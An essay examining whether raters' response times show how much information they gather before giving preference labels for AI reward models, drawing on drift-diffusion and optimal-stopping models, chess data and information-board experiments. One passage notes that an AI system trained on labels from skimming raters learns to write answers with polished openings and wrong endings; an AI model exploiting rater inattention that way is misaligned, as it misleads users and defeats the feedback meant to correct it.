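# Response time and deliberation effort as measures of how much information a person gathers before judging

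## What response time is supposed to show about a rater

Response time is the interval between the moment an item appears and the moment software records a person's answer to it. Psychologists, survey researchers and companies that train AI models all collect it, partly because doing so takes almost no extra work, since the program that shows the item can also time the answer. Suppose a rater (a person who judges, compares or labels items) sees two answers from an AI model, each about 300 words long, and submits a choice after 12 seconds. What can we infer from those 12 seconds about how the rater chose?

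Response time sets a rough upper limit on how much a rater can have read, but no lower limit. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a rater would read about 48 words in 12 seconds and need two and a half minutes to read both answers. A rater who submitted after 12 seconds therefore almost certainly did not read both in full. A submission after three minutes would not prove that the rater had read them, since the rater might have spent two of those minutes on the phone. Response time also doesn't show whether 48 words were enough to judge the answers.

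### From a rater's choice to a reward model

The rater's choice becomes a preference label, a record that a rater chose one of two outputs. Developers collect many such labels and fit a reward model to them: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the usual set-up, which *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) describes, each label consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the scores r relate to choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

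P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, and 88% when it is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to stop reading before the last paragraph, an answer with a polished opening and a wrong ending will score well, and the AI system will learn to write such answers.

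The formula does not represent how the rater arrived at the choice. The same label can come from confident deliberation or from a guess, as Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) offers a simple model in which the rater treats a sample carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise labels it at random. If careful raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and raters are careful on 70% of samples, the better answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the labels. The reward model then learns a score gap of about 1.3, instead of the 2.2 it would have learned from careful labels alone. Random labels shrink the gap but don't change which answer scores higher. Partial reading can do more harm, because raters who skip the same passage miss the same error,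 and collecting more labels does not remove a shared mistake.

Developers put work into checking whether raters paid attention. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the organisers set attention tests, asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices in the main phase, and removed more than 350 raters. Such screening has limits. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Response time is appealing by comparison because it requires no extra work from raters and is available for every label.

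### Exposure, evidence and effort

"How much information the rater gathered" is ambiguous between exposure, evidence and effort.

Exposure is how much of the available material the rater looked at, such as 48 words out of 600. Evidence is how strongly the material the rater saw favours one answer over the other. It is measured by the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of seeing this material if A is the better answer and the probability of seeing it if B is. A value of zero means the material fits both possibilities equally well. Effort is mental work, such as checking a calculation or keeping a long argument in mind, and it may yield neither exposure nor evidence. For example, a rater who goes over one confusing sentence five times works hard but sees no new material and may learn nothing.

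Two raters start with no leaning either way. The first reads all 600 words. Answer A has the clearer explanation, which is three times as probable if A is the better answer, and answer B has the more useful example, which is three times as probable if B is. The log-likelihood ratio is ln 3 − ln 3 = 0, so this rater has read everything and is still undecided. The second rater opens answer B, reads in its second line that 7 × 8 is 54, and judges this error twenty times as probable if A is the better answer as if B is. The log-likelihood ratio is ln 20, or about 3, which gives 95% confidence in A after a dozen words. Stopping there is sensible, provided the unread answer contains nothing equally bad.

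Even a rater who reads a response in full may have no preference to record. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored an identical one-line reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The reply is too short to skim, so the rater presumably read all of it each time, yet the three scores give no stable measure of what the rater values.

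Effort is the hardest of the three to infer from response time. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of job applications, notes that two workers with the same measured time may not have put in the same effort. To correct for this, it multiplies each worker's time by a personal efficiency factor, estimated from the quality of what the worker produced in that time. A rater who gives only a preference label produces nothing comparable from which to estimate that factor.

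### What the software records

A process measure is any record of how a person reached an answer, not of the answer itself. Some of the measures in use track reading more directly than others.

| Process measure | Physical record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Clock readings when the item appears and when the answer arrives | What the rater did in between |
| Time per part | Clock readings when the rater opens and leaves a page or panel | Whether the rater read the open page |
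| Scrolling | Which stretch of text was on the screen, and when | Where on the screen the rater looked |
| Clicks and keystrokes | Each press, with its time | What the rater read between presses |
| Cursor position | Which words the cursor passed over, and for how long | Whether the eyes followed the cursor |
| Gaze | Where the eyes pointed, many times a second | Whether the rater understood the words |
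| Revisions | Each withdrawn or changed answer | Whether the change came from new evidence, doubt or a slip |

Even total time has several definitions. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, measured the time from when the video loaded to the final submission. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used the time between one submission and the next, so breaks count as labelling time. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* used data from 32,669 students in an international digital reading test and measured the time from the start of a task to the response, which includes reading the instructions, reading relevant and irrelevant text, and deciding.

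Researchers who try to subtract idle time have to define it. According to *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, keystroke-based studies have for years dropped gaps above a threshold, which ranged from five minutes to an hour without much justification. *Process visualization feedback in news translation* counts any stretch of more than two seconds without a key or mouse event as a pause. That convention comes from research on writing, and applied to preference labelling it would class most silent reading as idle time.

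Data on time per part also need cleaning. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* timed each visit to a test page from the click into it to the click out of it. The study first had to remove nearly 15,000 of 85,848 logged events, because some participants had clicked through pages only to reach others.

Some studies track reading more directly than response time does. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred two AI answers so that words were legible only under the cursor, and counted a word as covered once the cursor had rested on it for 160 milliseconds. Papadopoulos and colleagues used an eye tracker that sampled gaze 250 times a second and registered a fixation when the eyes stayed within one degree for at least a tenth of a second. Even these more direct measurements can be interpreted in more than one way. De Langis and colleagues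 write that low word coverage could plausibly mean careless reading or a clear-cut decision, and that a path looping back and forth between the two answers could mean indecision or caution.

Revisions are ambiguous in the same way. *Understanding Adults' Spatial Cognitive Processes* includes deselected answers and the time to a participant's first action among its process measures. In the reasoning experiment of *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, participants rethought for an average of 20.1 seconds before changing an answer and 11.4 seconds before keeping it. They had also felt less sure of the answers they later changed, so a longer delay went with both more thinking and less confidence.

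### Two readings of a slow answer

That coincidence is the source of the main dispute over response time. On what may be called the care reading, a slow answer shows that the rater took care, so the label deserves more weight. Prolific, a platform through which researchers recruit paid participants, applies this reading to fast answers. Its help page *Why was my submission rejected?* tells participants that an unusually fast completion suggests they did not fully engage. Its guidance for researchers, *Who should I reject?*, permits rejection for speed only when a completion time lies three standard deviations below the mean. This limit is lenient, because whenever the standard deviation exceeds a third of the mean, the limit falls below zero and nobody can be rejected for speed. The same guidance forbids rejecting people for slowness and advises researchers to check attention by more reliable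 means than completion time.

On the near-indifference reading, a slow answer shows that the rater saw little difference between the options, so the label deserves less weight. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) write in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that faster decisions tend to indicate stronger preferences, and that slower ones often mean the person found the options nearly equal. They apply this idea to training reward models using the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the drift-diffusion model. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) need only the order of the response times. Their method can sort a rater's choices from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to put wider score gaps between the answers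 in the faster choices, but response times were of little use on the real preference data they tried.

A long response time is used both as a sign of care and as a sign that the rater was nearly indifferent, and these two readings lead to opposite treatment of the same data. If a rater compares two pairs of equal length, the first in 20 seconds and the second in 160, a developer who takes slowness as care trusts the 160-second label and may discard the other. A developer who takes slowness as near-indifference treats the 20-second label as a strong preference and the 160-second label as close to a tie.

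The two claims about the rater are compatible. Under the care reading, a long response time is a sign of exposure or effort, and under the near-indifference reading, it is a sign that the evidence was weak or balanced. A person can read with great care and find the answers about equally good. Their label would then reliably record a weak preference, and it would be sensible to keep it and fit a small score gap. But a time of 160 seconds could equally come from a slow reader with a firm opinion.

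*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily people can draw wrong conclusions from response times. In one of its data sets, 25 people made 70 choices each between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers had estimated each person's tastes and compared choices in which the two options were equally close in appeal. Participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the set contained more trials in which they found that option much more attractive. The raw difference was therefore weak evidence that selfishness is intuitive and generosity needs deliberation. In another experiment, players could contribute to a common pot, and the researchers varied how much a contribution cost. Across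 three cost levels, the link between speed and selfishness appeared, disappeared and reversed.

The error they identify is to conclude, because automatic processes are fast, that a fast choice must have been automatic. The same caution applies to reading a slow choice as a sign of near-indifference, since people slow down when options are close but can also be slow for other reasons. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, passes on another warning, that even the faster of two groups may have taken long enough to deliberate.

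### What a valid proxy requires

Measurement theory distinguishes the construct, which is what a researcher wants to know, from the indicator, which is what the researcher records. Response time is an indicator. The construct might be exposure, evidence, effort or preference strength (how much better the rater finds the chosen output), and showing that response time measures one of these does not show that it measures the others. *From byproduct to design factor* (2021) makes the general point, about log data from international tests, that the intended uses and interpretations of process measures require validation.

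A valid proxy must at least vary with its target. The target in the gaze study was the rater's own reported confidence. Response time separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common category. The number of times the eyes switched between the two images did so with 66.1% accuracy. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The gap was smaller on that measure, with 0.66 for time and 0.70 for switches, where chance is 0.5. So time carried some information about confidence, and a simple record of switching might carry more.

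To be a useful proxy, response time must also vary mainly with how much information a rater gathers, but many other things affect it. In the video study, labels filled in beforehand by an AI system cut the mean time from 190 to 146 seconds. The raters may have typed less or watched less, and the total times alone cannot distinguish the two. In *Temporal Simultaneity*, the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 as the raters gained practice, and the gaps looked nearly the same whether or not the raters agreed on the tweet. Sometimes longer times even accompany worse responses. Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents in a crowdsourced poll took longer than the others, with a median of 701 seconds against 489.

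Differences between people may matter most. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared the same 60 pairs of short stories, each story roughly 500 words long. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, but individual medians ran from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest rater would have had to read more than 500 words a minute, about twice Brysbaert's average for fiction, and also answer six questions in that time. The researchers considered inattention but kept the data because this rater was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the rater out moved the results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. The first reason has some force, but the second has little, since the seven raters together preferred the reasoning models' stories only 55.2% of the time. Removing someone who had chosen at random for every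 pair would, on average, have moved that figure by less than one point.

Finally, response time has to remain a measure of how much information raters gather once decisions depend on it. Prolific penalises participants for rejected submissions and removes those who collect too many, so they have good reason to avoid looking fast. A rater who expects a 12-second judgment to be rejected can read both answers to the end, or can choose after 12 seconds and leave the window open for another two minutes, and the total time will be the same.

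## What mathematical models say about time and information

A rater gathers evidence before submitting a label and stops after deciding that it is enough. Response time depends on both the gathering and the decision to stop, which economists and psychologists model together as a problem of when to stop. Their models show the conditions under which a longer response time means that the rater gathered more information.

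### The stopping problem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the problem of when to stop gathering information and decide. A standard example is an inspector who tests items from a batch one at a time and decides after each test whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another item. Every test improves the decision but costs money.

For a rater who compares answers A and B, suppose that one of the two is better and that the rater starts with no leaning. Reading and thinking produce a running total X of impressions, which rises with each impression in favour of A and falls with each one in favour of B:

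X(t) = ±μt + σW(t)

The drift μ is the speed at which the total moves in the right direction, upwards if A is better and downwards if B is. The second term is noise. W(t) is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time whose value at time t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, and the volatility σ sets the size of its swings. So X is normal with variance σ²t, and its mean is μt if A is better and −μt if B is. The logarithm of the ratio between these two normal densities is the rater's evidence, the log-likelihood ratio L:

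L(t) = 2μX(t)/σ²

If A is better, X averages μt, so L averages 2(μ/σ)²t. The fraction μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio: how fast useful evidence arrives relative to random variation. It is low for hard problems. The same relation holds on average when the rater stops at a moment that depends on the evidence so far:

expected evidence = 2(μ/σ)² × expected time

Expected evidence here means the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the better answer, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Evidence for the wrong answer counts as negative. Time measures information only if we know the rate at which evidence arrives, 2(μ/σ)². If that rate is half a nat per minute, raters who spend two minutes on average gather one nat on average. At a twentieth of that rate, they gather only 0.05 nats in the same time.

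The rater must also choose when to stop. Let a right choice be worth 1 to the rater and a wrong one 0, and let each unit of time cost c. If the rater knows μ and σ, the best rule is to continue until L reaches l, and then choose A, or −l, and then choose B. These thresholds stay where they are as time passes, because L already summarises everything the rater has seen and new evidence keeps arriving at the same rate. A rater who stops at a threshold is right with probability p, where l = ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected evidence is pl − (1 − p)l, which equals (2p − 1)l. Dividing by the rate, and writing s for (μ/σ)², gives

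mean time = l(2p − 1)/(2s)

Greater accuracy takes longer, and the rater wants the p at which p − c × mean time is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best p:

2s/c = (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)) + 2l

In the examples below, time is in hours and c is 1, so the rater would give up one hour to turn a choice that is certain to be wrong into a right one.

### Fixed thresholds

The simple drift-diffusion model uses the same noisy total. The rater stops when X reaches +b or −b, and researchers usually estimate b and the drift from people's choices and times rather than deriving b from a cost. The model allows both readings of a slow answer, because the mean time rises when a careful rater sets wide thresholds and when a nearly indifferent rater has a small drift. For example, a mean of eight minutes could come from a rater with clear evidence (s = 16) who stops only when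 98.8% sure, or from one with poor evidence (s = 1) who stops when 68% sure.

With the thresholds held fixed, harder problems take longer. Suppose b is set so that a rater judging a pair with s = 4 takes 8.0 minutes on average and is right 83% of the time. With the same b, the rater takes 4.1 minutes on an easy pair with s = 33 and is right 99% of the time, but takes 9.2 minutes on a hard pair with s = 1 and is right 69% of the time. People often behave this way. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), 40 people and then another 220 solved puzzles that required working out an abstract rule. They deliberated longer over the harder puzzles, and their solutions to these varied more.

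In the simple model, however, slow and fast answers to a single problem are equally accurate. The odds that a rater who stops at time t has chosen correctly are exp(2μb/σ²), which does not depend on t, because every answer ends at the same threshold and therefore with the same amount of evidence. If one rater takes three times as long as another over the same pair, the slower rater has more exposure but is no better informed about which answer is better, because the slower rater's total only fluctuated more before reaching the threshold.

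In *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making*, Dörpinghaus, Roldán and colleagues (2015) prove that in Wald's test, where observations arrive one by one, the time taken to decide adds no information about which hypothesis is true once the decision is known. The proof requires equally likely hypotheses, symmetric noise and accumulated evidence that lands exactly on a threshold. The last condition holds approximately when each observation adds little evidence. If raters worked like this, a developer with many labels for one pair would gain nothing by giving more weight to either the slow or the fast ones.

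Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, call this pattern speed–accuracy independence. They count a choice as accurate if it is the option the person picks more often on repeated trials, since personal preferences have no objectively correct answer. They call the pattern a speed–accuracy trade-off when accuracy rises with the time taken, and speed–accuracy complementarity when accuracy falls.

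Speed and accuracy trade off if somebody else decides when the rater must answer, as in time-pressure experiments. At s = 4, a rater interrupted after 4 minutes would be right about 70% of the time, and one interrupted after 16 minutes about 85%. When raters decide for themselves when to stop, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy on a given problem falls, rises or stays constant over time exactly as the thresholds narrow, widen or stay constant. If the thresholds narrow, late answers are less accurate because they rest on less evidence than early ones.

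When the easy and hard pairs from the example above are pooled, the quick answers come mostly from the easy pairs, where raters are right 99% of the time, and the slow ones mostly from the hard pairs, where they are right 69% of the time. Quick answers are therefore more accurate in the pooled data (complementarity), even though speed and accuracy are independent on each pair. A developer who saw this pattern might wrongly conclude that taking longer makes a rater's judgment worse, when the slow labels mostly come from harder comparisons.

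### When the rater does not know how far apart the answers are

In Wald's model, the rater knows that one answer is better by a fixed amount and only has to find out which. But a rater comparing two essays may well find them equally good. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) instead models a person who is uncertain about the value of each option. The person starts with a normally distributed belief about each value, receives noisy signals of both, and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time.

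A person may think for a long time and still have a running total near zero. If they know that the options differ by a fixed amount, they would attribute this to noise and, in effect, start afresh. If they don't know the difference, they will infer that the options are probably about equally good, so more thought would help little. Each further impression also changes their belief less, because the belief already rests on many others. For both reasons, a person who doesn't know the difference becomes readier to stop, and their thresholds eventually shrink to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t.

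Accuracy can fall considerably as response time increases. Fudenberg and colleagues give a simple approximation to the thresholds that works well for long times. With a cost of 0.05 per unit of time, noise and initial uncertainty both equal to 1, and a true difference of 0.5 between the options, the approximation implies that a person who stops after 4 units of time chooses the better option 73% of the time. For a person who stops after 9 units, the figure is 62%.

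More time brings more information, which by itself would make later answers more accurate, but two selection effects lower their accuracy. A person who happens to receive strong signals early can stop early and will usually be right, and strong signals are more common when the options are far apart. Fudenberg and colleagues show that these effects together outweigh the gain from additional information, so accuracy averaged over many decisions declines with time, provided the person's initial beliefs about how much options tend to differ are correct. When a person judges the same pair repeatedly, the decline need not be steady, because the evidence thresholds for stopping can rise for a while before they fall.

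Moral judgments show a similar pattern. In the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants judged some scenarios repeatedly. In every controversial scenario, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took longer on average than answers that matched it. If the usual choice counts as the accurate one, accurate answers were faster on average, which is complementarity. The researchers also found no evidence that participants who spent less time on a scenario were less consistent, which counts against haste as the explanation for inconsistent answers.

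The prediction applies only to decisions of the same kind, made by people who value their time similarly. People expect apartments to differ more in value than lunches do, so they will think longer about two apartments than about two lunches, even if the actual difference in value is the same. A person with time to spare will also take longer and be right more often than a person in a hurry. A company that pools labels from careful and hurried raters may therefore find that slow labels are more accurate overall, even if each rater's slow labels are less accurate than that rater's fast ones.

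The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the cost of thinking is constant. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if this cost can change over time in any way, any shape of threshold can be optimal. Stopping optimally then implies almost nothing about accuracy. The cost changes, for example, for a rater who earns a fixed hourly wage but is getting bored or wants to finish before lunch. In data from an earlier experiment, however, Fudenberg and colleagues' approximate thresholds described more of the participants than constant or exponentially falling thresholds did.

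### Chess moves as a field test

Laboratory choices are often simple and the stakes small. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied professional chess, where players decide how long to think about each move within a total time limit of about two hours or more. They analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017, all by players rated at least 2,500, which is grandmaster level. They left out each player's first fifteen moves because players memorise openings.

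The researchers scored the moves by running the chess program Stockfish 14 on every position, to a search depth of 24 moves. A move counted as good if Stockfish ranked it best. Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, with an estimated rating of 3,544 against 2,856 for the world champion at the time. The study therefore has an outside standard of quality for each decision, which preference data lack.

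The researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game. Players thought longer when they had more time left, when the program had to search more positions, and when the best and second-best moves were closer in value. Each additional minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point drop in the chance of playing the best move. The drop was still 1.6 points per minute after the researchers adjusted for remaining time and both measures of difficulty.

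Their explanation follows the model with an unknown difference. Players who see a strong move early play it early, and those who are still thinking after several minutes tend to be in positions where the signals are weak. The result does not show that a player would do better by thinking less about a given position. The number of positions a program must search is only a rough guide to how hard a human finds the choice, and part of the remaining 1.6 points may reflect difficulty that neither measure captures. Among moves that took equally long, players did slightly better with more time left, by 0.06 points per extra minute.

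The finding is still a problem for a developer who wants to filter labels by response time. These experts have strong reasons to care, yet on average they are least likely to find the best move when they deliberate longest. Deleting their fast decisions would have removed many of the best ones.

### When the rater can see the difficulty in advance

In the drift-diffusion model with fixed thresholds, the rater stops at the same strength of evidence whether a pair is easy or hard. But a rater who opens two long proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may see at once that an hour of study would hardly help. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) uses Wald's problem to study how long such a person takes if they know the signal-to-noise ratio and set the best thresholds for it. As problems get harder, accuracy always falls, while expected time first rises and then falls.

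The table uses the condition for the best p to compare a rater who keeps the fixed thresholds from the earlier example with one who adjusts them to each problem.

| s | Accuracy, fixed thresholds | Mean time, fixed thresholds | Accuracy, adjusted thresholds | Mean time, adjusted thresholds | Expected evidence, adjusted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | 69% | 9.2 min | 62% | 3.5 min | 0.12 nats |
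| 4 | 83% | 8.0 min | 83% | 8.0 min | 1.07 nats |
| 33 (easy) | 99% | 4.1 min | 98% | 3.6 min | 3.92 nats |

For the rater who adjusts, the mean time is about 0.059 hours at both s = 1 and s = 33, differing by two seconds, although the easy pair (s = 33) yields 33 times as much evidence as the hard one. The mean time peaks at 0.136 hours near s = 5 and is 0.134 hours at s = 4. If the problem is almost hopeless, with s = 0.1, the rater gives up after about 22 seconds on average and is right 51% of the time.

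Two opposing effects produce the upside-down U. When evidence arrives faster, each minute improves accuracy more, so it is worth gathering more evidence. But any given amount of evidence also takes less time to gather. Between s = 1 and s = 4, the rate of evidence rises fourfold and the amount the rater wants rises ninefold, so the mean time more than doubles. Between s = 4 and s = 33, the rate rises about eightfold, but the amount wanted rises less than fourfold because a rater who is already 83% sure has less to gain from further reading, so the mean time falls.

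Gonçalves extends the result beyond Brownian motion to a broad class of models in which gathering information takes effort, assuming that response time increases with total effort. Total effort is zero when information takes no effort to gather, and also when it takes so much that people gather none. Somewhere in between, total effort is positive, so time cannot keep rising with difficulty. In this broader class, though, the curve may have more than one peak.

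Whether response time can measure a problem's difficulty depends on whether the person can see that difficulty beforehand, a condition made explicit in the 2026 version of the paper (Gonçalves, 2026). If people do not adjust their stopping rule to the difficulty, response time rises with difficulty and can serve as a measure of it. It cannot if they see the difficulty beforehand and adjust optimally. Real raters probably fall in between, since some difficulties are obvious from the prompt and others emerge only while reading.

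In the chess data, players took longer on harder positions, even in estimates that did not assume a linear relation between difficulty and time. Perhaps grandmasters with a tournament at stake seldom face a position where thinking isn't worth the time. A rater with 200 comparisons to make and little at stake in each may face many such cases.

People also judge difficulty differently. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026), in *Complex for Whom*, developed tools to elicit how complex people find a choice problem, and report that behaviour that looks odd across a whole sample can come from one subset of people who approach the problem in a particular way. Similarly, the average response time over raters need not have a single peak even if every rater's time rises and then falls with difficulty, because the peaks can occur at different levels of difficulty.

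Some tasks let people decline to answer, which shows when they give up. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, studied this in three experiments on problem solving and general knowledge, with 596 participants. In her account, people answer once they are confident enough or reach a time limit, and they opt out if their confidence is below a separate threshold. The confidence level at which people opted out stayed about the same regardless of how long they had spent, what rewards were offered, and whether the option said "don't know", "skip" or "help". If a labelling task has no such option, a rater who gives up must still pick one of the two answers.

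### Time and ability

Even if we cannot infer from response time how hard a problem is, we might still infer how able the rater is. Gonçalves examines this with a model in which people choose how hard to think at each moment. More effort makes the evidence clearer but is more taxing, and a given effort is less taxing for an abler person. The optimal plan is to keep effort constant over time and proportional to ability, so greater ability has the same effect as an easier problem.

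A rater who is four times as able therefore has four times the s. On the hard pair from the table, s rises from 1 to 4 and the mean time rises from 3.5 to 8.0 minutes. On the easy pair, s rises from 33 to 132 and the mean time falls from 3.6 to 1.2 minutes. The abler rater is more accurate on both pairs. Similarly, some students hand in an exam early because they have finished, and others because they are stuck.

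A company that ranked its raters by speed would get opposite rankings from easy and hard batches, and possibly no ranking from a mixed one. Gill and Prowse studied repeated games in which players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, and found that cognitive ability had no effect on average response time.

Gonçalves proposes another way to measure difficulty, which is to pay people a small bonus for choosing one particular option and see how far their choices shift. People who have learnt little will give up the better option for the bonus much more often than people who have learnt a lot. With the numbers above, a bonus worth a hundredth as much as a right choice would raise the share of raters choosing the answer with the bonus by about 1.9 percentage points at s = 1 and by only 0.02 points at s = 33. The method suits preference data because it needs no answer key. But detecting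 such small shifts takes many judgments, and the bonus biases raters' labels towards the answer that earns it.

### Time as the price of information

Response time is easier to defend as a measure of what information costs the rater than as a measure of how much information the rater gathers. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, estimate that cost without using time, by raising the reward for a right answer and measuring how accuracy changes. If people go from 75% to 80% accuracy only once a right answer is worth a dollar, the extra attention must cost them about five cents, which is what those five points add to their expected reward. Adding up such steps gives the total cost of reaching any level of accuracy, much as an economist works out a firm's costs from how much it produces at each price.

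In the experiment reported in the working-paper version, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), each of 814 online workers saw 40 screens with 24 polygons and had to say whether more of them had seven sides or nine. The difference between the two counts was 1, 2, 3 or 6, and stayed the same for each worker. A right answer earned between 0 and 32 points, which raised the worker's chance of winning $10. The researchers compared their cost estimates with response times across the combinations of difficulty and reward. The correlation was 0.80 for mean time and 0.88 for median time. Accuracy correlated less strongly with time, at 0.44 and 0.56.

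People took longer in conditions where attention took more effort, and response time correlated more strongly with that effort than with accuracy. But these correlations are between averages for whole conditions, so they are weak evidence about any single answer. The researchers also excluded the 412 workers who finished all 40 screens in under five minutes, because as a group they did no better than chance at any level of reward. The correlations therefore describe only people who took at least five minutes.

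The method assumes that people choose the best balance between the reward for accuracy and the cost of attention, and that one cost curve can represent everyone in a group. It also requires a known right answer and a reward that the researcher can vary, and a developer has neither for ordinary preference labels. Caplin and colleagues found that workers spent considerable time on screens that earned no points, where the method sets the cost of attention at zero. Habit or interest in the puzzle may explain some of that time, and a rater may likewise spend time on an answer because it is enjoyable to read.

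Even if response time measured the cost of information perfectly, it would not show how much information the rater gathered. Gonçalves cites the polygon experiment to support the assumption that time increases with the cost of information, and from that assumption derives response times that rise and then fall as difficulty increases. In the worked example, three and a half minutes had the same cost on both pairs but yielded 0.12 nats of evidence on the hard pair and 3.9 on the easy one.

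## Experiments that record what people look at before they judge

Researchers can record which facts a person looked at and for how long, though nobody can directly observe how much evidence the person has gathered. Some researchers hide every fact until the person asks to see it, and others track the person's eyes. They can then check whether people who take longer also look at more facts.

### Information boards and eye trackers

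An information board is a grid in which each box hides one fact, such as the rent of one apartment. People open boxes until they are ready to choose. Mouselab, which John Payne and colleagues developed, puts the grid on a computer screen and logs which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long.

In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) used a version of Mouselab in which only one box could be open at a time. They had considered letting boxes stay open, but people might then have clicked through many boxes mechanically and thought about the contents afterwards. In that case, the log would not have shown what they were attending to. Even with this restriction, a person can look at one number while still thinking about the previous one.

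The layout of the board also affects the search. Mouselab users tend to start at the upper left and move right. Gabaix and colleagues put the most informative columns on the left, and when people opened a new box in a row, they chose the leftmost unopened one more than 90% of the time. This pattern fits both a search for the most useful facts and a habit of reading from left to right.

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where the eyes point while all the facts stay visible, so it interferes less with the search. When researchers compared the two techniques on choices between apartments and between gambles, people using Mouselab searched more systematically and took longer to acquire information. Times from an information board are therefore probably longer than the same search would take on an ordinary page. People's choices also differed between the two techniques, although Gabaix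 and colleagues cite other studies in which Mouselab barely changed what people chose.

Neither technique records understanding, since a person can look at a fact and still misread it, forget it or take no notice of it.

### What a response time is made of

A record of looking lets researchers split a response time into parts:

response time = items inspected × average time per item + time after the last look + remaining time

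Response time includes the time spent on each item, counting return visits, and the time spent moving between items or interrupted. It also depends on the number of items inspected, which is the only part that counts as exposure. A change in any of the other parts can hide a difference in the number of items inspected.

Suppose three raters each compare two answers of 15 sentences, with about 15 words to a sentence. For simplicity, the remaining time is zero.

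| Rater | Sentences read | Seconds per sentence | Seconds after the last look | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 of 30 | 4 | 8 | 120 s |
| Ben | 10 of 30 | 7 | 50 | 120 s |
| Chloe | 28 of 30 | 3 | 3 | 87 s |

Ana and Ben have the same response time, but Ana read almost three times as much. Chloe read as much as Ana and finished 33 seconds before Ben. A developer who discarded every label that took less than 100 seconds would lose Chloe's and keep Ben's. Ben may have spent his last 50 seconds weighing the answers or replying to a text message.

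The experiment by Gabaix and colleagues gives enough figures for a rough split of this kind. They asked 388 Harvard undergraduates to choose among eight goods, each a row of ten boxes containing gains and losses in cents. Students earned the sum of the row they chose. The first box in each row was visible and the other 72 boxes were hidden. In one part of the experiment, students had 25 minutes to play as many of these games as they liked, with a 20-second wait between games.

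On average, they played 28.7 games, opened 26 of the 72 hidden boxes in each game, and spent 0.98 seconds on each box. The waits took about 550 of the 1,500 seconds, which left 33 seconds per game. Opening 26 boxes took about 25 of those, and the other seven or eight went to everything else, such as adding up a row, moving the mouse and making the final choice.

Students spent about three-quarters of their time in this task inspecting boxes. That favours response time as a measure of exposure, but the task suits this measure unusually well because every item was a single number that took about a second to read. A rater may skim one sentence of an AI answer and spend half a minute checking the next. The three-quarters figure also comes from averages over all students and games, so it doesn't show whether the students who took longest opened the most boxes.

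The number of boxes opened is only a rough guide to how much a person could learn. Gabaix and colleagues drew the amounts in each column at random, with a variance that fell steadily from left to right. If the first column had a variance of 1,000, the second had 900 and the tenth had 100. The four boxes in columns 2 to 5 of a row then have a combined variance of 3,000, and the four in columns 7 to 10 have 1,000. Two students could each open four boxes in the same number of seconds, but one student's boxes could have three times the combined variance of the other's and so be more likely to change which row looks best.

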